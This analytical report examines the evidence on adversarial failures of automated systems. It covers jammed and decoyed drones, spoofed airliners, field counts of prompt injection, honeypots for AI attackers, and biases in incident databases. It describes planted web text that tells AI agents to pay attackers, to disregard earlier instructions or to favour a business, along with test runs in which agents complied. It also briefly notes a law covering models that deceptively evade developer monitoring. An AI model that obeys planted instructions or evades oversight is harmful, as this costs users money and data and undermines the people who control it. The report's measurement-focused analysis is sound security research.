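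Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports similar complaints. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit near Kharkiv, said trees confused the software and it could mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. He found the software most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible. In one operation, his team switched the AI on only after the first hit.

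A civilian drone searching for a lost car could make the same mistakes with trees and puddles, which are not enemy countermeasures. Some of the battlefield evidence therefore shows failures that can happen without an adversary. The war still contributed to these failures, because jamming forced the drone to rely on its camera.

Soldiers' low opinion of AI targeting in 2024 partly reflects poor installation, as well as problems with recognition. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian drone company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that interest in AI guidance collapsed between March and June 2024, after another company sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. He said units configured the kits badly and concluded that the guidance didn't work. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but his explanation is plausible.

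#### The manufacturers' numbers

CSIS, an American think tank, gives a far more favourable account in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that drones recognise targets from an average of 1 km away in combat, or 2 km in good conditions.

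A drone that no longer needs a radio link near its target should do better under jamming, so some improvement is very likely, but its size is much less certain. CSIS describes the new success rate as three to four times the earlier one, but the ranges it gives allow anything from 3.5 times (a rise from 20% to 70%) to eight times (from 10% to 80%). Success also means arriving within a "reasonable radius", a looser standard than hitting a particular point on a tank. The summary doesn't give the number of flights or show whether the two groups of drones had similar pilots, targets and amounts of jamming. Many of the people interviewed make or buy these systems.

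The recognition ranges conflict with the manufacturer's report of trouble at 500 metres, though different cameras and aircraft could explain the difference. Patt's testimony gives a reason for caution when comparing groups of drone users. Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones reached about 50% "efficiency", while those that depended on companies for changes struggled to reach 20%. Units with their own programmers probably differ in other ways too, and if they were also the first to adopt autonomous navigation, a comparison would attribute the effects of their skill to the software.

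By 2026, machine vision was in wider use, but fibre-optic cable had become the more common way to counter jamming. A drone connected to its pilot by cable needs no radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reported in September that 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, found that pilots still flew drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final approach. The Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, likewise reported in September that AI helped drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not fully replace the operator.

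Interceptors, which attack other drones in the air, seem more advanced. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* records a system that proved effective in combat trials and automates 95% of the interception process. The 95% figure does not measure how often the interceptor hits its target.

When soldiers abandon unreliable AI targeting software for cable, the software stops producing failures. A fall in complaints could therefore mean either that developers improved the software or that fewer people were using it.

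### Spoofing and the airliners in the way

To spoof a satellite receiver, an attacker needs an imitation signal strong enough that the receiver follows it instead of the real ones. In a simpler variant called meaconing, the attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay. RUSI's account of the JDAM mentions meaconing of the encrypted military signal only as a hypothetical. Armies have little reason to publish cases in which it worked.

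Jamming and spoofing are much better documented in civil aviation, although airliners are rarely the target. Armed forces transmit false signals to protect bases and cities from drones and missiles, and any aircraft within range receives them too. Civil GPS signals are easier to imitate than military ones because they are public and unencrypted. Inside GNSS, a trade magazine, reported testimony to the US Congress in June 2026 that the newest satellites in service give military users eight times the earlier protection against jamming, and that the next generation will give them 63 times. Neither improvement covers civil signals. The witness represented an industry alliance that was asking Congress to modernise GPS.

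The aviation record is good because the aircraft produce it automatically. Most airliners broadcast their position about once a second, along with a code for how reliable their navigation equipment estimates that position to be. Jamming lowers the code, while spoofing produces impossible tracks, such as an aircraft that jumps a hundred miles sideways or several aircraft that all appear to be at Beirut airport. Aircraft without interference broadcast too, so analysts can calculate the share affected, which almost none of the weapons data allows. GPSJam, a public map by the programmer John Wiseman, marks an area red when more than 10% of the aircraft over it report poor navigation accuracy.

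OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, used this kind of data in its 2024 report on spoofing. It counted an average of about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August. The August figure is about 1.5% of the world's roughly 100,000 daily airline flights. That average is of little use for planning a flight, because spoofing was concentrated around the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and a few other regions, and most routes elsewhere had none.

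Spoofing can cause false alarms in an airliner's cockpit, sometimes long after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. The ground-proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" warning at cruising height. The system is conventional software, and it is working as designed with the position it has. The more serious danger is that pilots who hear several false alarms may start to ignore them and miss a real one, which sounds the same.

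OPSGROUP's members want regulators to act, so the association has an interest in showing a large problem. But it didn't choose which aircraft to count, and other people can check the broadcasts. The data are incomplete because ground stations don't receive every broadcast. They also show when an aircraft's position was wrong, but not whether the crew noticed or what they did about it.

Someone deliberately transmits the false signals that affect airliners, but nobody is studying the airliners' defences and adjusting the signals to beat them. The rate of spoofed flights is therefore easier to interpret than a weapon's hit rate, though it can still change overnight when an army moves its transmitters.

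### Decoys and false successes

Decoys damage the record more thoroughly than jamming does. When a jammed shell misses, somebody watching through a drone's camera can often see the miss. But when a missile hits a wooden rocket launcher, the operator sees the intended target explode and logs a success. The person checking the strike may be looking at images from the same camera the operator used. Correcting the entry takes evidence from another source, ideally someone who can inspect the wreck up close.

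This happened on a large scale after NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslav forces in Kosovo. NATO's pilots used conventional weapons and their own eyes, with no machine learning. Yugoslav troops built artillery pieces from logs and old truck wheels, and protected a bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river nearby as a fake one. After the war, a US Air Force team searched the ground on foot and by helicopter. Newsweek obtained the team's unpublished findings in 2000 and compared them with the wartime claims:

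| | Claimed during the campaign | Found by the ground team |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 18 |
| Artillery pieces | 450 | 20 |

Decoys explain only part of the gap. Pilots may have struck the same wreck twice or misjudged a near miss, and Yugoslav troops had time to tow damaged vehicles away before the team arrived. NATO's September 1999 review, which also used pilots' videos and satellite images, credited the campaign with 93 tanks. NATO had an interest in a high count because it had to justify the war, while a low count gave Newsweek a scandal to report. The true number probably lies between 14 and 93, a very wide range for objects as large as tanks.

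Ukraine's decoys have fooled newer sensors. Ukrainian officials told reporters in August 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine had good reason to publicize this, because it embarrassed Russia and might make Russian crews hesitate before firing at real launchers. An American diplomat remarked that Russia had by then claimed more hits on HIMARS than the United States had sent launchers. This is some indirect support for Ukraine's account, although Russian exaggeration could also explain it.

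Russia also uses flying decoys, sending unarmed drones alongside armed ones so that Ukrainian crews waste ammunition on them. Shooting one down counts as an interception, so the interception rate can rise while the same number of armed drones gets through. If defenders stop 80 of 100 armed drones and 95 of 100 decoys, their rate is 87.5%, compared with 80% without the decoys, but 20 armed drones get through either way. RUSI's *Iskander*, a study of a Russian ballistic missile, also advises caution about interception percentages, because they encourage readers to imagine a fixed chance of stopping any missile when a few large events account for most of the data.

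#### Can software see through a decoy?

CSIS reports that AI-powered recognition "counters decoys and camouflage, which can deceive the human eye". This could be true of some decoys. A model trained on thousands of images might detect a wrong proportion that a tired operator would miss, and a heat-sensing camera can help identify an inflatable tank because it has no warm engine. But CSIS's summary gives no test results for the claim, and it adds that the models need constant new data because opponents refine their tricks. Stepanenko notes that footage of the Lancet-3 showed it striking some artillery and rocket launchers but never attacking camouflaged targets. This is weak evidence of a limitation, because armies choose which videos to release.

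A proper test would place real vehicles and decoys in the same landscape, let the people hiding them revise their methods, and record both strikes on decoys and failures to strike real vehicles. Both matter because software that rejects any suspicious target would avoid every decoy but also miss many real tanks. The public sources contain nothing close to such a test for any weapon in Ukraine.

The closest example is an anecdote about a US test that Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, tells in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had trained a detection system on several days of footage of Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked disguised as a fir tree.

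A human guard would have noticed Marines giggling under a cardboard box as they crossed open ground. The system had learned to recognize people walking, so it missed them. Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, and no technical report accompanies it, so it can't be used to estimate a detection rate. Developers may well have fixed this weakness since. But the story shows how easily people can find an input outside a model's training data when they are allowed to try, even with no knowledge of the software.

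### How far the cases generalize

Most of the equipment in these cases processed its inputs more or less as designed. GPS receivers lost a signal or accepted a false one, and cameras recorded a convincing fake. Systems with a second, independent source of information tended to be less affected. Ukrainian officials told the Post that Britain's Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable to jamming because it has two ways of navigating besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. A second source should also help any system that depends on one channel an opponent can reach, whether or not it uses machine learning.

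The percentages are a poor guide to other settings. A hit rate from Ukraine applies to one weapon on one part of the front over a few weeks, while the opponent was working to lower it. Even the better rates, for spoofed airliners, measure exposure to a signal, and a different aircraft could handle the same signal better or worse.

For learned systems, the record can show that a failure mode exists but rarely how common it is. The puddles mistaken for vehicles are probably the best guide to failures in civilian use, because that error occurred without an opponent. The Marines' disguises better illustrate what happens once someone has a reason to look for a weakness.

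## What do field records of prompt attacks show?

Planted text stays where the attacker put it, unlike a jamming signal, so researchers can find and count it. But they usually can't see whether an AI ever read it or what the AI did next.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a scam from the summer of 2026 that illustrates the difference between an attempt, a success and a harm. The security company Zscaler discovered a fake documentation page for a Python library, with hidden text instructing AI coding agents to buy a $3 licence key from the attacker. Planting that text was an attempt. If someone's agent paid, the attempt would be a success, and the owner's lost $3 would be the harm. Zscaler's own agent paid during a test, which showed only that the attack could succeed.

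### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

A language model receives instructions and outside material through the same channel, and nothing in the combined text reliably marks whose instructions the model should follow. Microsoft (2025) describes the result as data that the model "misinterprets as instructions". Developers can label outside material as untrusted, but the model still has to treat it that way every time. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) warns that a company can't solve this problem once and then stop working on it.

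Whether a text is an attack depends partly on what the user asked the agent to do. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. The sentence is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but sending the report is part of the job if the user has told the agent to do whatever the document asks. Anyone who searches the web for planted text sees only the document and has to guess what the user asked for.

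### Searching the web

The most detailed count covers 1.2 billion web addresses. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. They searched for these phrases in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 31,206 matches in total.

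Many matches were not actual injections, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers labelled similar matches in groups, read the unresolved ones individually, and confirmed 15,387 as injections. They rejected 57% of the Common Crawl matches, so counting every keyword match would have more than doubled the total from that source.

About half of the confirmed cases got less scrutiny because they were in HTTP headers, technical fields that a server sends before the page itself. The researchers accepted every match there because they thought such phrases have no ordinary reason to be in a header. The rule is sensible, but it means nobody judged those matches individually.

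Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injection on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in Common Crawl, or about one in 87,000, which seems too few to support their description of it as "widespread". The other 1,757 hosts in their collection came from Censys and Shodan, where they searched directly for injection phrases, so those hosts can't be used to estimate how common prompt injection is.

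Most of the collection consists of copies of a few texts. The researchers grouped texts that differed by only a few words into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the cases. The most common template, which asks for random numbers in place of the real task, appears 3,504 times. Another appears on 1,463 pages on just two hosts. A third template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the collection. That number almost matches the 1,017 hosts that use one unusual header field, which suggests that a single operator or piece of software may be responsible. The total of 15,387 cases is therefore a poor estimate of how many people are planting text.

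#### Who plants the text, and why

About 70% of the injections are in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Tiny lettering, text in the background colour and similar tricks bring the hidden share to about 87%. Hidden text isn't necessarily malicious. Site operators supplied 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data, and many were trying to keep AI systems away from their content.

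| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

One injection can have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than 15,387. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot detection as defensive, but these overlap heavily. The collection has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must appear in both of the first two rows. Much of the "offensive" text appears to come from website owners trying to ruin scrapers' results. Data theft, which EchoLeak showed to be possible, is very rare in this collection.

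Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after its own scan of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks and experiments, along with some attempts at self-promotion, and few signs of skill. Both teams used the same archive and similar lists of phrases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods had differed more.

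Google's researchers also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They didn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Much of the planted text on the web isn't new. Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies of affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of the copies they found already contained an injection.

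#### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds only known phrases, so it misses new wording, most text in other languages and instructions inside images. The EchoLeak email, which its designers worded as if for a human reader, would probably have matched none of the phrases. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, and a site can show planted text to AI agents while serving a clean page to the archive.

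The search method also shapes the findings. Many of the phrases Khodayari and colleagues searched for were commands to replace the model's task outright, so the search was bound to find many injections of that kind. They report that 99% of the injections fit this pattern, and they advise defenders to concentrate on it. Subtler attacks may be rare on the web, or this search may have been unable to find them.

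#### Did models follow the text?

An instruction planted on a page is only an attempted attack until an AI follows it. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%).

The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the comment tags and styling that would show that a passage is hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for full HTML. The researchers warn that some HTML pages were too long for the models to produce a usable answer, and that these failures can look like resistance. But excluding the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so they probably explain little of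 the gap.

In six runs the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These figures don't measure how often agents in use fail. The researchers removed duplicates before picking their sample, so a text that appeared once had the same chance of selection as one copied onto thousands of pages. The models were also only writing summaries. An agent that can send email or spend money might fail more or less often, and its failures would do more damage.

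### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that records whoever attacks it. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built one at Palisade Research to look for AI agents that were hacking autonomously. The AI systems it records are attackers, so its counts don't show how often anyone attacks an AI, although people sometimes group it with the evidence on prompt injection.

The trap uses prompt injections planted by the defenders, who put instructions for AI readers in the server's login message, its files and its replies to commands. A language model may act on this text, which an ordinary attack script ignores. A human hacker might also follow the instructions, so the researchers measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, too quickly for a person to read the text and type a reply.

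Palisade Research's honeypots logged 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents in about three months. The latest counts on the project's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, which run into December 2025, are 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The confirmed agents passed both the injection test and the timing test.

That is about one potential agent for every 1.2 million interactions, which isn't the share of hackers who use AI, since a single address accounts for 156,368 of the interactions. The trap also detects only agents that follow the planted text, and an agent that ignores it looks like an ordinary bot. As models get better at resisting prompt injection, the count could fall while the number of AI attackers rises. Attackers who choose their targets, as the operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted did, are unlikely to bother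 with a random public server.

In a test they ran while building the trap, Reworr and Volkov found that commands to ignore earlier instructions worked less well on their GPT-4o agent than a note posing as an important message from the agent's user. The web collection consists largely of the weaker kind of attack, so its low compliance rates may be due more to clumsy writing than to strong models.

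Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* records attacks on decoys that imitate AI software. In some sessions, the attackers apparently told an agent to run a command that would contact a server they controlled. If the server received the contact, they knew the agent had complied. The successful sessions ended with the attackers installing cryptocurrency-mining software.

This comes closer to a recorded success than anything in the web searches. But Wiz, which sells cloud security, inferred the prompts from the commands that ran and from published techniques, because it had not captured them. An attacker might have run the same commands through an ordinary software flaw, as others did elsewhere in Wiz's data. The machines were also decoys, so the miners had no real victim.

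### Researchers and criminals

Disclosures and threat reports describe individual attacks in more detail, but they mix researchers' demonstrations with crime. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. One team, from Manifold Security, found that a browser extension could fake a user's click to make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's email. The attack worked because the assistant's extension didn't check that the click was real. Although it may be listed as an attack on AI, this is an ordinary software bug, and no planted text fooled the model.

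Headlines don't reliably show whether an article describes a demonstration or a crime. The title *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) makes clear that the article reports a possibility. But the title of an October article, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026), would fit a crime or an experiment equally well.

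Criminals are clearly interested in prompt attacks. The fake documentation page that Zscaler reported was live and included a request for real money. A second site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and contained instructions for agents to treat it as the genuine one. The attackers had manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find both sites. Mascellino reports no victims of either.

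Zscaler then tested the sites on its own agent, running it with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. That 15% rate may not hold for other agents, because Zscaler chose the models and built the agent. In the other test, two models accepted the fake cryptocurrency site, but none did when they also had the real site to compare it with. An agent's susceptibility can evidently depend on what else it reads.

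Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July, describes closed forums where criminals advertise tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices start at about $150 a month. An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers, but the product may not work. Proofpoint's researchers thought it debatable whether an agent would process the text hidden in one of the PDFs. In November, Underhill (2026) pointed out in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not shown widespread exploitation.

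Proofpoint's researchers speculate that criminals have been slow to switch because deceiving people still works so well. They cite only one concrete real-world case. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam page containing text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve its advertisement.

Confirmed losses are scarce. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported a handful of known victims as of May. Darktrace sells protection against such emails, so it had an incentive to report more. Atherton's roundup includes an unusual case in which someone apparently planted a message in Morse code, a trading bot reportedly obeyed it, and money apparently disappeared as a result.

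### What platform operators can see

Companies that run email services or AI products can observe traffic that outsiders can't, so their records are more useful than most vendors' claims. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses, not criminals or researchers, were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to promote themselves. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a request already filled in, part of which tells the assistant to remember the business as a trusted source.

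Microsoft identified over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft's researchers had reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. The count therefore shows that the links were circulating, but not how many people clicked them or whether any assistant changed its advice.

The effect would be hard to trace in any case. Chang and colleagues note that a planted rule can stay in an assistant's memory until a later session, when the assistant may treat it as trusted guidance. A user who asks for a recommendation in that session may see no sign of where the assistant's preference came from.

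Even this fairly simple count is wrong in an incident database. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) mentions "over 50 companies", which appears to be the number of prompts rather than the number of businesses behind them.

Better numbers may come from Microsoft, whose customer notice *MC1422060* (2026) announced an email filter for prompt injection, switched on by default for some business users from early July. Microsoft could use the filter to publish the share of emails that contain an attempt, which nobody outside the company can calculate. The share would cover only attempts that the filter recognises, and EchoLeak's email got past an earlier Microsoft filter. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the figure, since it sells both an assistant that it wants people to trust and the software that protects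 it.

### Attempts, successes, harms and possibilities

The sources can look as if they disagree about how serious prompt injection is, when often they are counting different things.

| Source | What adds one to the count | What that is | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search by Khodayari and colleagues | A known phrase planted on a page | Attempt | Whether any AI read it |
| Model trials by Khodayari and colleagues | A model follows planted text while summarising | Success in a test | What an agent with tools would do |
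| Palisade Research decoys | An intruder responds to the bait | An AI attacker, probably | How many AI attackers ignored the bait |
| Wiz decoys | An intruder attacks imitation AI software | Attempt, sometimes an apparent success | Which prompts the attackers used |
| Microsoft email records | A distinct prompt inside a link | Attempt | Whether anyone clicked |
| Researchers' disclosures | An attack works for its inventors | Possibility | Whether criminals use it |
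| Proofpoint forum reports | A tool is on sale | Intention | Whether the tool works |
| Press reports of losses | Somebody says they lost something | Alleged harm | How many attempts came to nothing |

The rows can't be combined to estimate the number of successful attacks. Multiplying 15,387 injections by the 1.6% compliance rate gives about 240, but that number is meaningless because successes also depend on how many times agents read each page, which a crawl of the web doesn't record. A single page could produce hundreds of successes if 10,000 agents visited it, and none if no agent did.

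## Which failures never reach the record?

A thief who reads a company's email through its AI assistant has good reason to hide it, so the most successful attacks often go unreported. Incident databases also miss many accidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. The filters apply to AI incidents in general, and the last column below adds what can happen at each one when there is an attacker.

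| Filter | What has to happen | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | The attacker designs the attack to leave no visible trace |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises an AI failure as the cause | The victim blames a bug or a careless employee |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | The attacker deletes the logs, or the drone that held them lies behind enemy lines |
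| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The victim stays silent to avoid encouraging other attackers |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | The report stays in a classified file |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | The attack did no harm, or the rules exempt enemy action |

An attacker can interfere directly with the first three filters, but affects the later ones mostly by giving other people reasons to keep quiet. A hospital that reports an accident with its AI system risks embarrassment. If it reports a successful attack, it may also alert other criminals that the attack works.

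Differences at each filter compound because the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 noisy attacks, such as making an agent delete files, and 1,000 quiet ones, such as making it copy them, and both kinds do equal damage. Victims notice 80% of the noisy attacks, trace half of those to the AI and disclose half of the ones they trace, which leaves 200 in the record. They notice only 10% of the quiet attacks, trace half of those and disclose a fifth of the ones they trace, which leaves 10. These percentages are invented and cover only three of the six filters, but under them the record contains 20 times as many noisy attacks as quiet ones. A company that divided its security budget in proportion to the record would spend about 95% of it on noisy attacks.

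Now suppose the attackers switch 500 of their attacks from noisy to quiet. The record shrinks from 210 entries to 115, a fall of 45%, although the number of attacks and the damage stay the same.

Comparing incident data from two periods is common and otherwise sensible, but attackers benefit from changing the bias in which failures get recorded. Mengesha and colleagues recommend such comparisons over relying on absolute numbers because a bias that stays the same will cancel out. That is a fair assumption for many accidents, at least over a year or two.

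### The aircraft that did not come back

One form of this problem is survivorship bias, which occurs when people treat a sample containing only the cases that survived some selection as if it contained every case. The standard illustration is about American bombers in the Second World War. Returning aircraft had many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so officers wanted to armour the fuselage. The mathematician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in the engines were missing from the sample because they had crashed.

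The mathematics is real, but there is little evidence for the best parts of the story. Casselman notes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour. Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis did recall much later that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits.

The memoranda appeared in print only decades after the war, as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. One of them works through an invented mission of 400 aircraft:

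- 240 return without a hit.
- 119 return with holes: 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four.
- 41 do not return.

Wald assumes that enemy fire caused every loss and that each hit is equally dangerous, however many came before it. Call the chance of surviving one hit *q*. If 68 aircraft came back with one hole, about 68/*q* must have taken exactly one hit. If 29 came back with two, about 29/*q*² must have taken two, and so on. These numbers have to add up to the 160 aircraft that the enemy hit, which are the 119 with holes and the 41 that crashed:

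68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160

The solution is a *q* of about 0.85, so an aircraft survives an average hit 85% of the time.

To find the weakest part, the analyst also has to assume how hits were distributed across all the aircraft, including the lost ones. In the example, Wald assumes that hits are spread evenly over the aircraft, so a part with 27% of the surface takes 27% of the hits.

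| Part | Share of surface | Share of holes on returning aircraft | Chance of surviving a hit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 95% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 98% |

The last column is the share of holes divided by the share of surface, multiplied by 0.85. The engines have fewer holes than expected for their size, so some of the missing aircraft must have been hit in the engines.

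Returning aircraft alone can't show both where hits fall and how dangerous they are. Wald's argument uses an aircraft with only two parts. If every returning aircraft has all its holes in the first part, the enemy may never hit the second part, or every hit there may be fatal, and the holes would look the same in both cases.

It was reasonable to assume that wartime gunners spread their hits evenly, and Wallis recalled that Wald had good evidence for this. The assumption fails when an enemy can aim. If the gunners in the example had put 31% of their hits on the engines, the same holes would mean that an aircraft survives an engine hit only 52% of the time and that hits anywhere else are harmless. If they had put only 16% there, the same holes would mean that engine hits are harmless.

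Attackers can target specific weaknesses in AI systems, and an analyst who sees only the incidents doesn't know how often they tried each one. If a database contains few failures caused by calendar invitations, agents may handle invitations safely, attackers may not have tried them yet, or the attacks may be working without anyone noticing.

Wald knew that 400 aircraft had set out. A typical AI incident database records some of the failures but doesn't show how often the systems were used.

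### Which way each bias pushes

| Source of bias | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Nobody logs failed attacks | Attacks look more successful than they are |
| Victims don't know about an attack | Quiet attacks look rare |
| An operator logs a hit on a decoy as a success | The weapon looks more accurate than it is |
| Armed forces keep their own failures secret | Their systems look more reliable |
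| Propagandists publicise the enemy's failures | The enemy's systems look less reliable |
| Researchers and vendors gain from publishing new attacks | Novel attacks look common compared with old or dull ones |
| Companies seldom report defences that held | Defences look weaker, and nobody learns which ones work |

Attacks often fail because a defence held. Neither side writes these cases up, because the attacker has no success to boast about and there is no damage for the defender to explain.

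Cybersecurity specialists have collected incident data for much longer than AI researchers and still have this problem. Mengesha and colleagues examined two editions of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which cover November 2023 to October 2025. Verizon counts an event as an incident if it compromises a system or its data, and as a breach if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. Among large financial companies, about 87% of recorded incidents were breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. Among financial companies of all sizes, the shares were 28% and 34%.

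Large companies probably deal with lesser incidents internally and call in outside investigators, some of whom supply Verizon's data, mainly when they suspect a breach. That would explain these figures better than the largest banks being by far the easiest to rob. The 96% therefore reflects when big banks ask for help and is no guide to how often attacks on them succeed.

Incidents also go unrecorded when the victims don't notice them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users make up for weak monitoring when a service is slow or gives bad answers, because they notice the problem. They are much less likely to notice data theft if the assistant keeps giving good answers. A company could therefore have a fairly complete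 record of ordinary faults but almost no record of thefts.

Late reports make the latest incident counts too low. If victims take a year to discover most quiet attacks, last year's total will keep rising long after analysts publish it. Late reports can also inflate a count. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that later articles about the same event can become separate entries.

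Secrecy and propaganda distort the record most in war, where one organisation may control both the weapon and the news about it. An army that hides its own failures and publicises the enemy's makes its own equipment look better by comparison. If both armies do this, an outsider may find plenty of reports about each side's failures, nearly all of them written by the other side. Leaked documents such as the Ukrainian assessments of Excalibur are valuable partly because the army wrote them for its own use, although somebody still chose which ones to leak.

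Wartime records also can't be relied on to give a minimum, because claims about enemy losses can be too high, as NATO's count of destroyed tanks in Kosovo was. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a hard lower bound, reasoning that the real total can't be smaller than what people have documented. But even in civilian data, the minimum depends on how somebody reads the entries. When they had a language model count victims in 21 entries about deepfake investment scams from 2025, its estimate ranged from 23 to 970,166.

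When failed attacks are missing from the record, a defence looks weaker than it is. Missing records of successful attacks that go unnoticed have the opposite effect. The sizes of these two biases are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### What reporting laws add

A law that requires companies to report incidents mainly helps with disclosure. It can't make a company report an attack it hasn't noticed, though the prospect of an investigation may encourage the company to keep better logs.

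The EU's AI Act has two such duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems and requires reports to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that the Act considers a systemic risk to report to the EU's AI Office. A "serious incident" triggers both duties. According to Sidhu and colleagues, this means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the deadline is two days for a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

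The EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules don't cover near misses, and they wouldn't cover a flaw with no known victim, such as EchoLeak. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so its incident reports won't include jammed drones or deceived missiles.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only a handful of developers and a short list of "critical safety incidents". Most items on the list require very serious harm. For example, unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or injury. One exception, more interesting for the study of misalignment, is a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is harmed, provided that it materially increases catastrophic risk and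 happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has adopted California's definition of an incident. An earlier version would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

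Regulators might learn a great deal from these reports without any new data reaching the public databases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure, and nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine the reports or share them publicly.

Mengesha and colleagues also found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. This finding depends on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes China among the places with a mandate, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government.

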